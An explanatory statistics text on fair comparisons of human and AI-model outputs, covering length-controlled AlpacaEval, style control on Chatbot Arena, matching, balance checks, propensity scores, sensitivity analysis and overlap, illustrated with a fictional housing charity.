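Each extra word in a specialist's answer went with an empathy rating 0.00235 points lower, while the system's ratings rose by a non-significant 0.00107 per word. If both slopes are taken at face value, the system's lead in empathy is about 0.47 points larger at 211 words than at 73. The specialists' slope could mean that extra words made them sound colder, or that the wordiest specialist had a less sympathetic style. The raters also correctly identified the source in 80.7% of ratings, so their opinions of AI could have affected the scores whatever the answer's length.

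### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The most developed corrections for length come from comparisons between models. AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which a model and a fixed baseline model both respond to 805 instructions, and a language model judges their answers. By 2024 its scores clearly favoured long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) corrected for this by estimating how often the judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's. This is a controlled direct effect of the model, with the difference in length fixed at zero.

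Their method predicts each of the judge's preferences with a logistic regression:

P(model preferred) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers become more than 50% and negative numbers less.

The model term is θₘ − θ_b, the difference between a coefficient for the evaluated model and one for the baseline. It represents the model's general advantage beyond what the other two terms account for.

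The length term is φ × tanh(ΔL / SD), where ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, SD is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions, and φ is how strongly the judge responds to length. Tanh rises steeply around zero and flattens toward 1 for large positive numbers and −1 for large negative ones, so an extra hundred words matters much more when the two answers are similar in length than when one is already far longer.

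The instruction term is (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ, where γₓ describes how difficult instruction x is for the baseline and the ψ coefficients describe how much each model's chances depend on that difficulty. For instance, if the baseline is strong at coding, most challengers might do worse on coding instructions. The choice of model doesn't affect an instruction's difficulty, but including difficulty makes the other estimates more precise.

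The researchers estimate difficulty from all the models together and then fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model doesn't change older scores. To get the corrected win rate, they remove the length term, compute the probability for each instruction from the other two terms, and average the results.

Suppose that a model has a model term of −0.2, that φ is 0.8, and that its answer is longer than the baseline's by 1.5 standard deviations. Take an instruction for which the instruction term is zero. Since tanh(1.5) is 0.905, the length term is 0.8 × 0.905 = 0.724. The calculation is:

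raw: logistic(−0.2 + 0.724) = logistic(0.524) = 63%

at equal length: logistic(−0.2) = 45%

The model wins most comparisons when outputs are left at their original lengths, but the regression estimates that it would lose most of them at equal length. As with the charity's warning and padding, the formula can't show which figure is right.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by changing how much the models wrote. They asked each model either to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information, or to answer with as much detail as possible. The table gives the win rates of three models against the baseline, the standard version of GPT-4 Turbo.

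| Model | Win rate | Concise answers | Standard answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Corrected | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Without the correction, one sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. With it, the rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. For Claude 2.1 the corrected rate still varied by 12 points. The correction may have removed too little of the judge's preference for length, or the concise answers may have left out something useful, in which case the corrected scores should differ.

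The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena's votes had not been corrected for length, so this suggests that the AI judge gave length more weight than human voters did, but it does not show that human voters give length the right weight.

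#### The guard against truncated answers

A developer can cheat a simple version of this correction by cutting a model's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer is much better than the baseline's and about as long. The model will lose almost every comparison where its answer was cut and win the others. A regression would attribute the losses to shortness and predict that the model would win nearly every comparison at equal length.

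Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty for large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor performance to length only where the data strongly support it, and otherwise to the model. The penalty reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate, and made almost no difference to the scores of models whose answers had not been manipulated.

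A simpler correction averages a model's win rate among answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate among shorter ones. It was even more vulnerable to the same trick, which raised the score by 40.8 points because a few good answers could make up a whole group and so count for half the score.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena had to rank many models without comparing every pair equally often. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength, β, and assumes that:

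P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B)

The model can predict results for pairs that have never been compared. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 and 3 to 2. Multiplying them gives odds of 3.5 to 1 that A beats C, or 78%. Users' votes may not follow this rule. For example, people might prefer A to B for its layout and B to C for its accuracy, but still prefer C to A.

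LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced a version of the ranking that controls for the length of an answer and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain the method, which adds these features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × bold + γ₄ × lists)

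Each feature is a difference between the two answers. For length, the method divides the difference by the combined length, so the feature is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. All models share the same γ coefficients, which account for the average effect of style on votes, so the β coefficients give the style-controlled ranking.

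The ranking changed noticeably. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had done surprisingly well, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on difficult prompts. Length had a far larger effect than any of the formatting features.

Li and colleagues warn that their data are observational and that length may correlate with real quality. For example, working through the steps of a reasoning question can make an answer both longer and more accurate. The regression can't separate the effect of length from that of quality, so it may penalise a model for reasoning well.

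The site, now called Arena, later extended the method to tone. It counted emojis and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. With these features added, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more restrained tone, rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of comparisons.

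Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of comparisons. Arena suggests that this happens when users ask a chatbot to insult them, with prompts such as "Roast me", so that a harsh tone is part of the request. A single coefficient for each tone treats that tone as equally irrelevant to every request, though a cheerful tone may suit a birthday message but spoil a letter of condolence.

The data company Scale AI has applied a similar method to votes by users of its chat application. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a response won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

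Scale AI also controlled for loading time, because users tended to prefer responses that took longer to arrive. The adjustment moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. The company suggests that users may have taken a long wait as a sign of care, but it also found that extended thinking improved results on harder prompts. Some slow responses were probably better because the model had spent longer on them, so controlling for loading time probably removed part of a real advantage.

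Style control is still in use. Arena publishes a style-controlled text ranking as a dataset, and a maintainer added a missing top-ten model after the user andreferretti reported it in *Text style control is out of sync*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which runs to October 2026, also lists rankings for images, web development and agents. Arena now shows each model's rank with a rank spread, the range of positions that the statistical uncertainty allows. A correction that moves a model by a place or two within that range may mean little.

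### Applying these corrections to people

A researcher comparing advisers with one model could use the same kind of regression. With only two competitors, the Bradley–Terry difference in strength is just the win rate on a different scale. The correction comes entirely from the length feature, and there is much less information for estimating its effect than there would be with many competitors.

A leaderboard compares the same two models many times, and each sometimes writes the longer answer, so the votes show how length affects their chances of winning. AlpacaEval had more than 120 models and 805 instructions. The forum study had only 195 pairs, and the chatbot's answer was usually much longer. Arena's measure of length difference is 0.60 for answers of 211 and 52 words, the same as for answers of 400 and 100 words. If hardly any pairs have answers of similar length, the result at equal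 length is an extrapolation.

#### The shape of the length effect

The form of the equation matters a great deal when the regression extrapolates. Suppose the charity's advisers always write 100 words, while the model writes 200 words for half the letters and 300 for the other half. Judges prefer the model's replies 60% of the time at 200 words and 69% of the time at 300. The table shows what three versions of the length feature imply about replies of equal length.

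| Length feature | Value at 200 words | Value at 300 words | Model's estimated win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in words | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Difference divided by combined length, as on Arena | 0.33 | 0.50 | 41% |
| tanh of the standardised difference, as in AlpacaEval, with no penalty on φ | 0.964 | 0.999 | Less than 1% |

All three equations fit the observed 60% and 69% exactly, so the data give no reason to prefer one. Yet the first implies that the two sources are equal, the second favours the advisers, and the third implies that the model would almost never win.

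The third result is absurd because AlpacaEval's feature wasn't designed for this situation. The differences of 100 and 200 words have a standard deviation of 50, so the standardised values are 2 and 4, where tanh is almost flat. The feature therefore barely differs between the two groups, and the regression fits an enormous φ to account for the difference in their win rates. A penalty on φ would prevent this, but it would also pull the estimate back towards the raw win rate of 64.5%. The answer would then depend mainly on how strong a penalty the analyst chose.

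These equations also make assumptions about how length affects judges. AlpacaEval's formula depends only on the difference between two lengths, so it treats a pair of 50-word replies like a pair of 500-word ones. If a model is better at long explanations and an adviser is better at short ones, the result at equal length depends on what that length is. Arena's method assumes that style has the same average effect whichever model wrote the answer. Guo and colleagues relaxed this assumption by estimating separate slopes for people and the system, and the slopes differed for empathy. However, estimating separate slopes requires enough variation in length on both sides, and in their study one specialist probably supplied much of that variation on the human side.

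If the charity's judges respond mainly to which reply is longer, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may have done, their preference would jump once the model's reply became longer than the adviser's. A smooth curve fitted to the observed pairs could miss that jump.

#### Quality that nobody measured

Even with the right curve, the estimated effect of length will be biased if something unmeasured affects both length and preference. This is especially likely with people, because they tend to write more when they have more time, care more or know more. Suppose an experienced adviser writes 200 words of excellent advice while a new one writes 50 words of poor advice. A regression that omits experience will attribute the better rating to the extra words. It will then predict that the new adviser could match her colleague by writing 150 more words.

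Hurried human answers can thus have the same effect as the truncated answers in AlpacaEval, even when no one is trying to cheat. A forum volunteer with little to offer may write one line, while one who knows the condition well may write three paragraphs. Because the longer answers do better, a regression will predict that physicians would do well at the chatbot's length. That prediction partly assumes that the hurried volunteers would have written good long answers, which perhaps they could not have done.

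The regression can also correct too little. If people write at length mainly when a question is difficult, and difficult questions lead to poorer answers, it will underestimate how much judges like long answers. Including the question's difficulty in the regression, as AlpacaEval does, helps with this problem but not with differences between writers. Correcting for those differences requires a measure of each writer's skill or several answers by each writer at different lengths.

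If the advisers type plain text and the model nearly always uses headers and lists, formatting and source almost coincide, so a regression can't separate judges' preference for lists from their preference for the model's advice. Some formatting differences also come from the software rather than the writer. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently format their responses when accessed through the company's programming interface, and that these models tended to rank lower. A charity whose staff write in a plain text box could similarly mistake an effect of the software for a weakness in its advisers' advice.

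Regression can still be useful despite these problems. It is most credible when both sources produce short and long answers to similar questions, when several people wrote the human answers, and when different reasonable length features give similar results. An analyst can report the raw win rate beside the corrected one and show how much the correction depends on the regression equation. In the charity's case, a range from 41% to 50% would be informative, while a range from almost 0% to 50% would show that the data can't support a correction.

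The charity could also adapt the verbosity test by asking its model for concise, standard and detailed replies to the same letters, having judges compare each version with the adviser's reply, and applying the correction to all three. Large differences between the corrected win rates would mean either that the equation is wrong or that the shorter replies had lost something useful, and a housing solicitor could read the replies to find out which. Similar rates would be some evidence that the correction works for the model's replies, but they would not show how the advisers would fare if they wrote more, because the test doesn't vary the advisers' replies.

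## Matching and balance checks

In matching, the analyst compares only the human and model outputs that are already alike on chosen features. A regression can go further and estimate how people and a model would compare at equal length even when the data contain few answers of equal length.

The main benefit of matching is that the result depends less on an equation. In *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, King and Nielsen (2019) use the term "model dependence" for cases where several statistical models fit the same data about equally well but give different estimates. The charity's three length features, which gave very different win rates, were an extreme case. King and Nielsen prove that closer matches reduce the maximum difference between such models' estimates.

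Matching also produces a list of unmatched responses. In the charity's regression example, all the model's replies were much longer than the advisers', so matching on length would have produced no pairs, and the charity would have seen at once that it had no comparable replies.

### From old files to matched pairs

The charity's old files are well suited to matching because the receptionist decided who answered each letter. Here are nine invented letters from those files.

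| Letter | Answered by | Topic | Words in the letter | Rating of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | Repairs | 150 | 8 |
| 2 | Model | Repairs | 240 | 7 |
| 3 | Model | Eviction | 300 | 6 |
| 4 | Model | Rent | 100 | 9 |
| 5 | Adviser | Repairs | 160 | 7 |
| 6 | Adviser | Repairs | 260 | 7 |
| 7 | Adviser | Eviction | 310 | 6 |
| 8 | Adviser | Eviction | 520 | 4 |
| 9 | Adviser | Eviction | 600 | 3 |

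The charity first chooses to match on the topic and length of the tenant's letter, because the receptionist looked at both and long letters tend to be harder to answer. Neither depends on who wrote the reply. Matching on the length of the reply, which can depend on the writer, would be over-control unless the charity wanted the controlled direct effect.

Matching then needs a measure of distance and a caliper, the largest distance allowed between paired letters. Here, the topics must be the same, the distance is the difference in word count, and the caliper is 30 words. Pairing each of the model's letters with the nearest unused adviser letter matches 1 with 5, 2 with 6 and 3 with 7. Letter 4 drops out because no adviser answered a letter about rent, and letters 8 and 9 also drop out.

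Before looking at any ratings, the charity checks balance, meaning how similar the two groups are on the chosen features after matching. The advisers' letters were on average 173 words longer than the model's among all nine letters, and 13 words longer among the three matched pairs. If the charity finds the 13-word gap too large, it can change the caliper or the features and match again.

It compares the replies only after that. The raw ratings average 7.5 for the model and 5.4 for the advisers, a gap of 2.1 points. Within the pairs, the differences are 1, 0 and 0, so the average gap is a third of a point.

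The order matters because the charity could otherwise try calipers of 20, 30 and 50 words and keep the one that made its new software look best. King and Nielsen point out that a researcher who chooses among several unbiased estimates after seeing them gets a biased one. Specialists in matching therefore advise against looking at outcomes until the matching is finished.

Dropping letters also changes the estimand. The estimate of a third of a point applies only to repairs and eviction letters of up to about 300 words, so the charity has learned nothing about letters on rent. King and Nielsen accept this kind of pruning if the researcher describes the group that remains.

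### Exact and coarsened exact matching

Exact matching requires identical values on every feature. It works for topic but rarely for word counts, since few letters have exactly 240 words. Coarsened exact matching sorts each feature's values into bins and requires only that matched letters fall in the same bins. Analysts often keep every letter in a bin that contains both groups and use weights to balance them. If a bin holds three of the model's letters and six of the advisers', each adviser letter counts half.

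Bin edges can separate letters of similar length. With bins of 201–300 and 301–400 words, letters 3 and 7 no longer match, although they differ by only ten words. A single bin of 201–400 words would let them match, but it would also let a 210-word letter match a 390-word one.

Wan (2026), in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsen Exact Matching*, objects that the word "exact" misleads people about such mismatches. If the receptionist tends to send longer letters to advisers, the advisers' letters will also tend to be longer within each bin, and collecting more letters won't change that. Wan therefore recommends running a regression on the original values after matching, but this restores some of the dependence on an equation that matching was meant to reduce.

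Narrower bins reduce this imbalance, but they soon contain too few letters to match. One common automatic rule divides each feature into ten bins when there are 300 observations. Four such features give 10,000 combinations of bins, so most of the 300 letters will be the only one in their combination.

### Propensity scores and the dispute about them

Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proposed a way around this shortage in 1983. The propensity score combines all the measured features into one number, the probability that an output with those features came from the model rather than a human. Analysts usually estimate it with a logistic regression and then match model and human outputs that have similar scores.

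Suppose the receptionist sends the model 80% of easy letters on busy days and 50% on quiet days. For hard letters, the figures are 50% and 20%. Easy letters from quiet days and hard letters from busy days then have the same score, 0.5. Half of each kind went to the model and half to the advisers, so among letters with this score, the model and the advisers received the same mix. Some pairs will match an easy letter with a hard one, but over many pairs these mismatches should favour each side about equally often.

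King and Nielsen think researchers should not match on the score, because this imitates an experiment that assigns every letter by a coin toss. Matching on the features themselves imitates a better experiment, which pairs similar letters first and then tosses a coin within each pair, so chance tends to create less imbalance.

They also describe a paradox. Once the groups are about as similar as random assignment would make them, tightening the caliper further discards letters more or less at random, which makes balance worse. For example, suppose each side has one easy and one hard letter left, so the balance is perfect. If the analyst drops one letter from each side at random, half the time an easy letter will be paired with a hard one.

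Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, replies that these mismatches are chance differences, which average to zero over many pairs or many repetitions of a study. King and Nielsen's measure of imbalance cannot average to zero because it counts every mismatch as a positive distance. There is also little reason to keep tightening the caliper, since Wan cites earlier research in which a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations, measured on the log odds of the score, removed more than 90% of the bias from confounding. Wan attributes the bias in King and Nielsen's simulations to their rule of reporting the largest estimate from hundreds of regressions.

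That rule is less artificial than it sounds, since King and Nielsen object to researchers picking among results. But Wan seems right that such bias comes from the picking, and a charity can prevent it by fixing its analysis in advance. Chance imbalance is harder to dismiss. A study with thousands of outputs can rely on mismatches cancelling, but a charity with 100 letters has only one small sample, and mismatches that would cancel on average across many samples may not cancel in that one. The charity would do better to match exactly on topic, use the propensity score within each topic, and adjust for any imbalance that remains.

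King and Nielsen concede that the alternatives run into a similar paradox, though much later in the pruning. In Wan's 2026 simulations, propensity scores reduced differences in group means more than coarsened exact matching did. Which method looks best depends partly on how one measures balance. Of 230 applied articles that King and Nielsen examined, only 6% used a procedure that alternated between matching and checking balance.

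### Matching on the text itself

The files may record only a topic and a date, but the text of the letters contains much more information about how hard they were to answer. In *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (2020), Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen developed a way to match documents on their text. They fit a topic model, which summarises each document by the share of it devoted to each subject, and calculate how strongly the document's words predict the treatment, which for the charity would be having the model answer. They then apply coarsened exact matching to both measures.

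A study of Chinese censorship matched posts on topics as well as a propensity measure so that people could judge the pairs. A propensity score alone might have matched a post about protests with one about pornography, because censors were equally likely to remove either. A reader could not tell whether such a pair was legitimate or a failure of the method.

They also tried text matching on 3,201 articles about international relations, 333 of them written only by women. An earlier study, in which research assistants coded the articles' content by hand, had found that women's articles received fewer citations. Text matching gave similar estimates without hand coding.

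Their most important warning for human–model comparisons is that matching on a text that results from the treatment introduces post-treatment bias. The charity should therefore match the tenants' letters, not the replies, although the replies are the obvious texts to compare. It should also handle length separately, because the method compares topic proportions and can pair a very short letter with a very long one.

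In *Matching with Text Data*, Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2019) tested how the choice of text representation and distance measure affects which articles are matched. They applied 130 combinations of the two to 3,361 articles from Fox News and CNN. Thirteen combinations found no pairs. The other 117 found 30,647 different pairs, more than three-quarters of which appeared under only one combination. Online participants then read a sample of 505 pairs and scored their similarity from 0 (unrelated articles) to 10 (articles about the same event).

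| How the articles were matched | Pairs found | Average quality, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 topics, each in two bins | 1,605 | 1.41 |
| 30 topics, each in three bins | 50 | 5.69 |
| Word counts, with cosine distance | 582 | 7.06 |

Cosine distance compares the mix of words in two documents regardless of their length. It did well here partly because the names and keywords in a news story identify the event, and Mozer and colleagues caution that another method might suit other texts. Two tenants can describe the same legal problem in different words, so the charity should run its own test. A housing solicitor could read a sample of paired letters, without the replies, and score how similar the problems are.

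The choice of words to match on can cause over-control. When Mozer and colleagues compared the partisan slant of 13 news outlets, they matched articles on nouns and verbs only, because matching on the full vocabulary might have removed some of the slant they wanted to measure.

### The standardised mean difference

With hundreds of pairs, the charity needs a number for balance. The usual one is the standardised mean difference, which is also how the reviews of empathy studies put their results on a common scale:

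SMD = (model's mean − human mean) / √[(model's variance + human variance) / 2]

The standardized mean difference (SMD) is expressed in standard deviations, so analysts can compare imbalance in word counts with imbalance in other variables, such as the number of legal issues. Many treat an SMD between -0.1 and 0.1 as acceptable.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, provide an example of severe imbalance. They took 59 messages that patients had sent through electronic health records and compared the clinicians' original answers with answers by Stanford's own GPT system. Its answers averaged 1,471 characters (SD 392) and the clinicians' 254 (SD 199). The calculation is:

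pooled SD = √[(392² + 199²) / 2] = 311

SMD = (1,471 − 254) / 311 = 3.9

This is 39 times the usual limit. To meet that limit, the averages would have to be within 31 characters, or about five words, of each other.

Thirty volunteers rated their satisfaction with the answers on a five-point scale, with three volunteers rating each answer. The AI's answers scored 3.96 and the clinicians' 3.05. The study design also favoured the AI, because the researchers had chosen the AI version that clinicians graded best, while the clinicians' answers were whatever they had originally sent.

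Kim and colleagues also examined length within each group. Among clinicians' answers, a one standard deviation increase in length was associated with satisfaction 0.23 standard deviations higher (P = 0.002). Among the AI's answers, the increase was 0.10 and not significant (P = 0.16). They suggest that extreme brevity may lower satisfaction. The results are consistent with an extra sentence helping a 250-character answer more than a 1,500-character one.

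Their results by specialty fit this explanation less well. Clinicians in internal medicine wrote the shortest answers, averaging 146 characters, but the association with length was practically zero in that group. Endocrinologists wrote the longest, averaging 362 characters, and received the lowest satisfaction of the three specialties, 2.90. These subgroups are small, and clinicians who wrote more may also have had more to say. But the data don't show that longer answers would have closed the gap with the AI.

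### Checks beyond the mean

The SMD has weaknesses even as a measure of averages. Hainmueller, in *Did You Achieve Balance?! Part II*, reports complaints that there is no formal criterion for how large an SMD is too large, and that researchers can manipulate the denominator. The choice of denominator matters even in honest work. Suppose matching cuts a gap in mean letter length from 60 words to 12, and the standard deviation falls from 100 words to 40 because matching removed letters of extreme length. The SMD falls from 0.60 to 0.12 with the original standard deviation, but only to 0.30 with the new one. An analyst should use the same denominator before and after matching.

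Groups with equal means can also have very different distributions. Suppose half the model's letters have 280 words and half have 320, while half the advisers' have 100 and half have 500. Both groups average 300 words, so the SMD is zero. Analysts can detect the difference with the variance ratio, which is one group's variance divided by the other's. The standard deviations here are 20 and 200 words, so the ratio is 100. Analysts want a ratio near 1 and often treat one above 2 or below 0.5 as a warning.

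Plots show where the groups differ. *Assessing Balance*, a guide to the matching software MatchIt, covers density plots, plots of one group's quantiles against the other's, and cumulative distribution plots, which give the share of outputs at or below each value. In the example above, half the advisers' letters have 250 words or fewer and none of the model's do, so the cumulative curves are 50 percentage points apart at 250 words.

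The guide also covers prognostic scores, which weight imbalances by how strongly they predict the outcome. The charity could use ratings of its advisers' earlier replies to predict, from a letter's features, how well an adviser would have answered it. If the average prediction is 6.5 for the model's letters and 6.1 for the advisers', the model still has easier letters, even if each feature looks nearly balanced.

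Another check is to train a classifier to guess which group each letter belongs to. Its C statistic is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random letter from the model's group than to a random one from the advisers'. A value of 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than chance. The charity should test the classifier on letters it has not seen, because a classifier can memorise accidental differences in a small sample. The charity should also show it only what the matching was supposed to equalise. A classifier that reads the replies may well recognise the model's prose even if the letters were equally hard.

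### Why significance tests mislead

Researchers often run a t-test on each feature and conclude that the groups are balanced if no difference is significant. Imai, King and Stuart (2008) call this the balance test fallacy in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*. The check is unreliable because a test result depends on the sample size as well as on the imbalance.

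Suppose the advisers' letters are longer than the model's by 0.3 standard deviations, with 200 letters in each group. The t statistic is 3.0 and the difference is significant (P = 0.003). If the charity discards 150 letters from each group at random, the expected imbalance is still 0.3 standard deviations, but the t statistic falls to about 1.5 and the P value rises to 0.14. Balance appears to improve only because the sample is smaller.

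King, in *Don't Use Hypothesis Tests for Balance*, imagines two groups that are identical except for one person. A test would find no difference, so a researcher might stop adjusting. But if fixing the remaining mismatch had no downside, the researcher should still do it, because even a small imbalance in an important feature can bias the result.

Descriptive measures don't settle how much balance is enough, which gives tests some appeal. Hansen and Bowers (2008), in *Covariate Balance in Simple, Stratified and Clustered Comparative Studies*, ask whether researchers can meaningfully combine descriptive comparisons with a test, perhaps a single one covering all the features. Such a test makes most sense in a randomised experiment, where a surprising imbalance may be a sign of a mistake in assigning participants. The receptionist never randomised anything, so the size of the imbalance is the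 better guide for her files.

### Restricting length in conference reviews

Researchers sometimes restrict both groups to a common range, which is a cruder method than matching. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, did this with 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Detection software had labelled 15,899 of the reviews as fully AI-generated. The researchers asked whether AI reviews of different papers resemble one another more than other reviews do, which would mean authors get less varied feedback.

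They converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, then calculated the similarity between reviews of different papers. Similarity averaged 0.486 among AI reviews and 0.467 among the rest, a standardised difference of 0.29. But the AI reviews were also longer, averaging 507 words against 424, and length might affect the similarity measure.

Baumann and colleagues therefore kept only reviews of 261 to 672 words, a range in which both groups had plenty of reviews. The averages became 0.480 and 0.471, and the standardised difference fell to 0.14. They conclude that the effect persists after accounting for length, but it is only half as large, so length, or something correlated with it, may explain a good part of the original gap. AI reviews could also still be longer on average within this range, so comparing reviews within narrow bins, say of 50 words,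 would be a stricter test.

They also compared reviews within each of the conference's 21 subject areas, which amounts to exact matching on subject. The AI reviews were significantly more similar in every area, but the standardised difference ranged from 0.02 in causal reasoning to 0.45 in infrastructure and systems. In a reversal of the balance test fallacy, a difference as negligible as 0.02 can reach significance because thousands of reviews make millions of pairs.

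None of this makes the two sets of reviewers alike. People who have an AI write their review may be busier or less expert than those who write their own, and review length doesn't measure either difference.

### Unmeasured differences and sensitivity analysis

Wan notes that balancing the measured features does not guarantee balance on unmeasured ones. For example, the receptionist may have sent distressed tenants' letters to the advisers, and distressed tenants may rate every reply lower. If the files don't record distress, the comparison could be seriously biased against the advisers even with perfect balance on topic and length.

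Measuring more variables helps. Mozer, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging text data for causal inference using electronic health records*, studied whether a heart scan helps patients with sepsis. They had 45 recorded variables for each patient but doubted that these captured everything behind the decision to scan, so they also matched on doctors' and nurses' notes. The charity could similarly look for signs of distress in the letters, though it could not learn from them how rushed an adviser was that day.

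Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the result. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, answers this for a risk ratio, RR, above 1:

E-value = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

Suppose that after matching, tenants rate 60% of the model's replies and 40% of the advisers' replies as helpful, a risk ratio of 1.5. The E-value is 1.5 + √0.75 = 2.37. To explain the whole difference, an unmeasured feature would have to be 2.37 times as common in the model's replies and also make a "helpful" rating 2.37 times as likely, after adjusting for the measured features.

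If one of these associations is stronger, the other can be weaker. When the hidden feature is a times as common in the model's group and multiplies the chance of a good verdict by b, it can create a risk ratio of at most ab / (a + b − 1). In the receptionist's files, easy letters were four times as common in the model's post as in the advisers', so a was 4. A hidden feature as imbalanced as that would need a b of only 1.8 to produce the full ratio of 1.5. An E-value of 2.37 is not very reassuring here, because the receptionist has already produced a larger imbalance on a feature the charity knows about.

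The charity should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1. If the interval starts at 1.1, that E-value is 1.43, so a much weaker confounder could make the result compatible with no difference.

Rosenbaum bounds serve the same purpose for matched pairs. Their parameter Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which two letters with the same measured features could differ in their odds of going to the model. If Γ is 1, either letter in a pair was equally likely to go to the model. For any Γ, if a reply's source has no effect on its rating, the model's reply has at most a Γ / (1 + Γ) chance of being the better-rated one in a pair.

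Suppose the model's reply gets the higher rating in 65 of 100 pairs, with no ties. The table gives the highest probability that the model's reply would win at least 65 pairs if a reply's source had no effect on its rating.

| Γ | Highest chance of the model winning a pair | Highest probability of 65 or more wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1.2 | 55% | 2% |
| 1.3 | 57% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 18% |

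The result looks strong if the matching removed all the confounding, but it could disappear if some hidden feature raised the odds of going to the model by 30%. This is a worst case, because the bound assumes that the hidden feature almost perfectly predicts which reply gets the better rating. The online supplement to *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* includes a sensitivity analysis of its citation study, where the articles' text may also fail to reveal some confounders.

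Neither method can tell the charity whether such a feature exists. The receptionist might, if someone asks her how she sorted the post.

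## When human and model outputs do not overlap

When the charity matched its old letters, it had to drop the one about rent because none of the advisers' letters matched it. Matching on features of the replies themselves can force it to drop far more, and the replies that remain are often not typical of the adviser or model that wrote them.

### The overlap condition

Overlap, also called positivity, is the condition that outputs with the same features occur in both groups. If X stands for the features that the analyst adjusts for, the condition is:

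0 < P(source = model | X = x) < 1, for every x in the population of interest

The probability in the middle is the propensity score. For rent letters in the old files it was 1, so the condition failed. Analysts often also require scores to fall within a narrower range, such as 0.05 to 0.95, because estimates become unstable when scores are close to 0 or 1.

Whether overlap holds depends on what X describes. If both sources reply to each of the charity's 100 letters, and X describes the letter, overlap is perfect. The charity can then estimate the total effect of using the model without adjusting for anything in the replies. Overlap can fail when X describes the replies, as it must if the charity wants to compare the two sources at equal length or in the same style.

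### Why overlap collapses for text

Suppose 70% of the model's replies contain a list, but only 30% of the advisers' do. In a sample with equal numbers of model and adviser replies, those with a list have a propensity score of 0.7 and those without one have a score of 0.3, so the two groups overlap amply.

Suppose there are 20 such features, all independent, each present in 70% of the model's replies and 30% of the advisers'. A typical model reply has 14 and lacks six. Each feature that is present multiplies the odds that the model wrote the reply by 7/3, and each missing feature divides them by 7/3. The odds are therefore (7/3)⁸, or about 879 to 1, and the score is 0.999. Real features are correlated, so the score would climb more slowly as features are added, but a text has far more than 20 features.

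In the extreme case, X is the complete text. Almost every text then occurs only once, so its score is 0 or 1. If an adviser and the model did write the same words, judges who don't know the source would have no reason to rate the two replies differently. A blind comparison that holds the whole text equal will therefore find no difference, even if one source is usually much better. The analyst has to let some features differ, and those should include the ones the study is about.

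An AI-text detector is in effect a propensity model because it estimates the probability that a model wrote a given text. Better detectors give scores closer to 0 and 1, so the scores of human and model texts overlap less.

Poor overlap can produce very large weights in inverse-probability weighting. This method keeps every output and weights it by 1 divided by the probability of its actual source, so that outputs unusual for their source stand in for missing ones. A human text with a score of 0.99 had only a 1% chance of being human, so its weight is 1/0.01 = 100.

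Suppose the charity has 100 human replies, of which 99 score 0.01 and one scores 0.99. The 99 ordinary replies have a combined weight of 100, the same as the single unusual one. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 200² / 10,101 ≈ 4

The 100 replies give about as much information as four equally weighted ones, and half the result depends on one person's reply.

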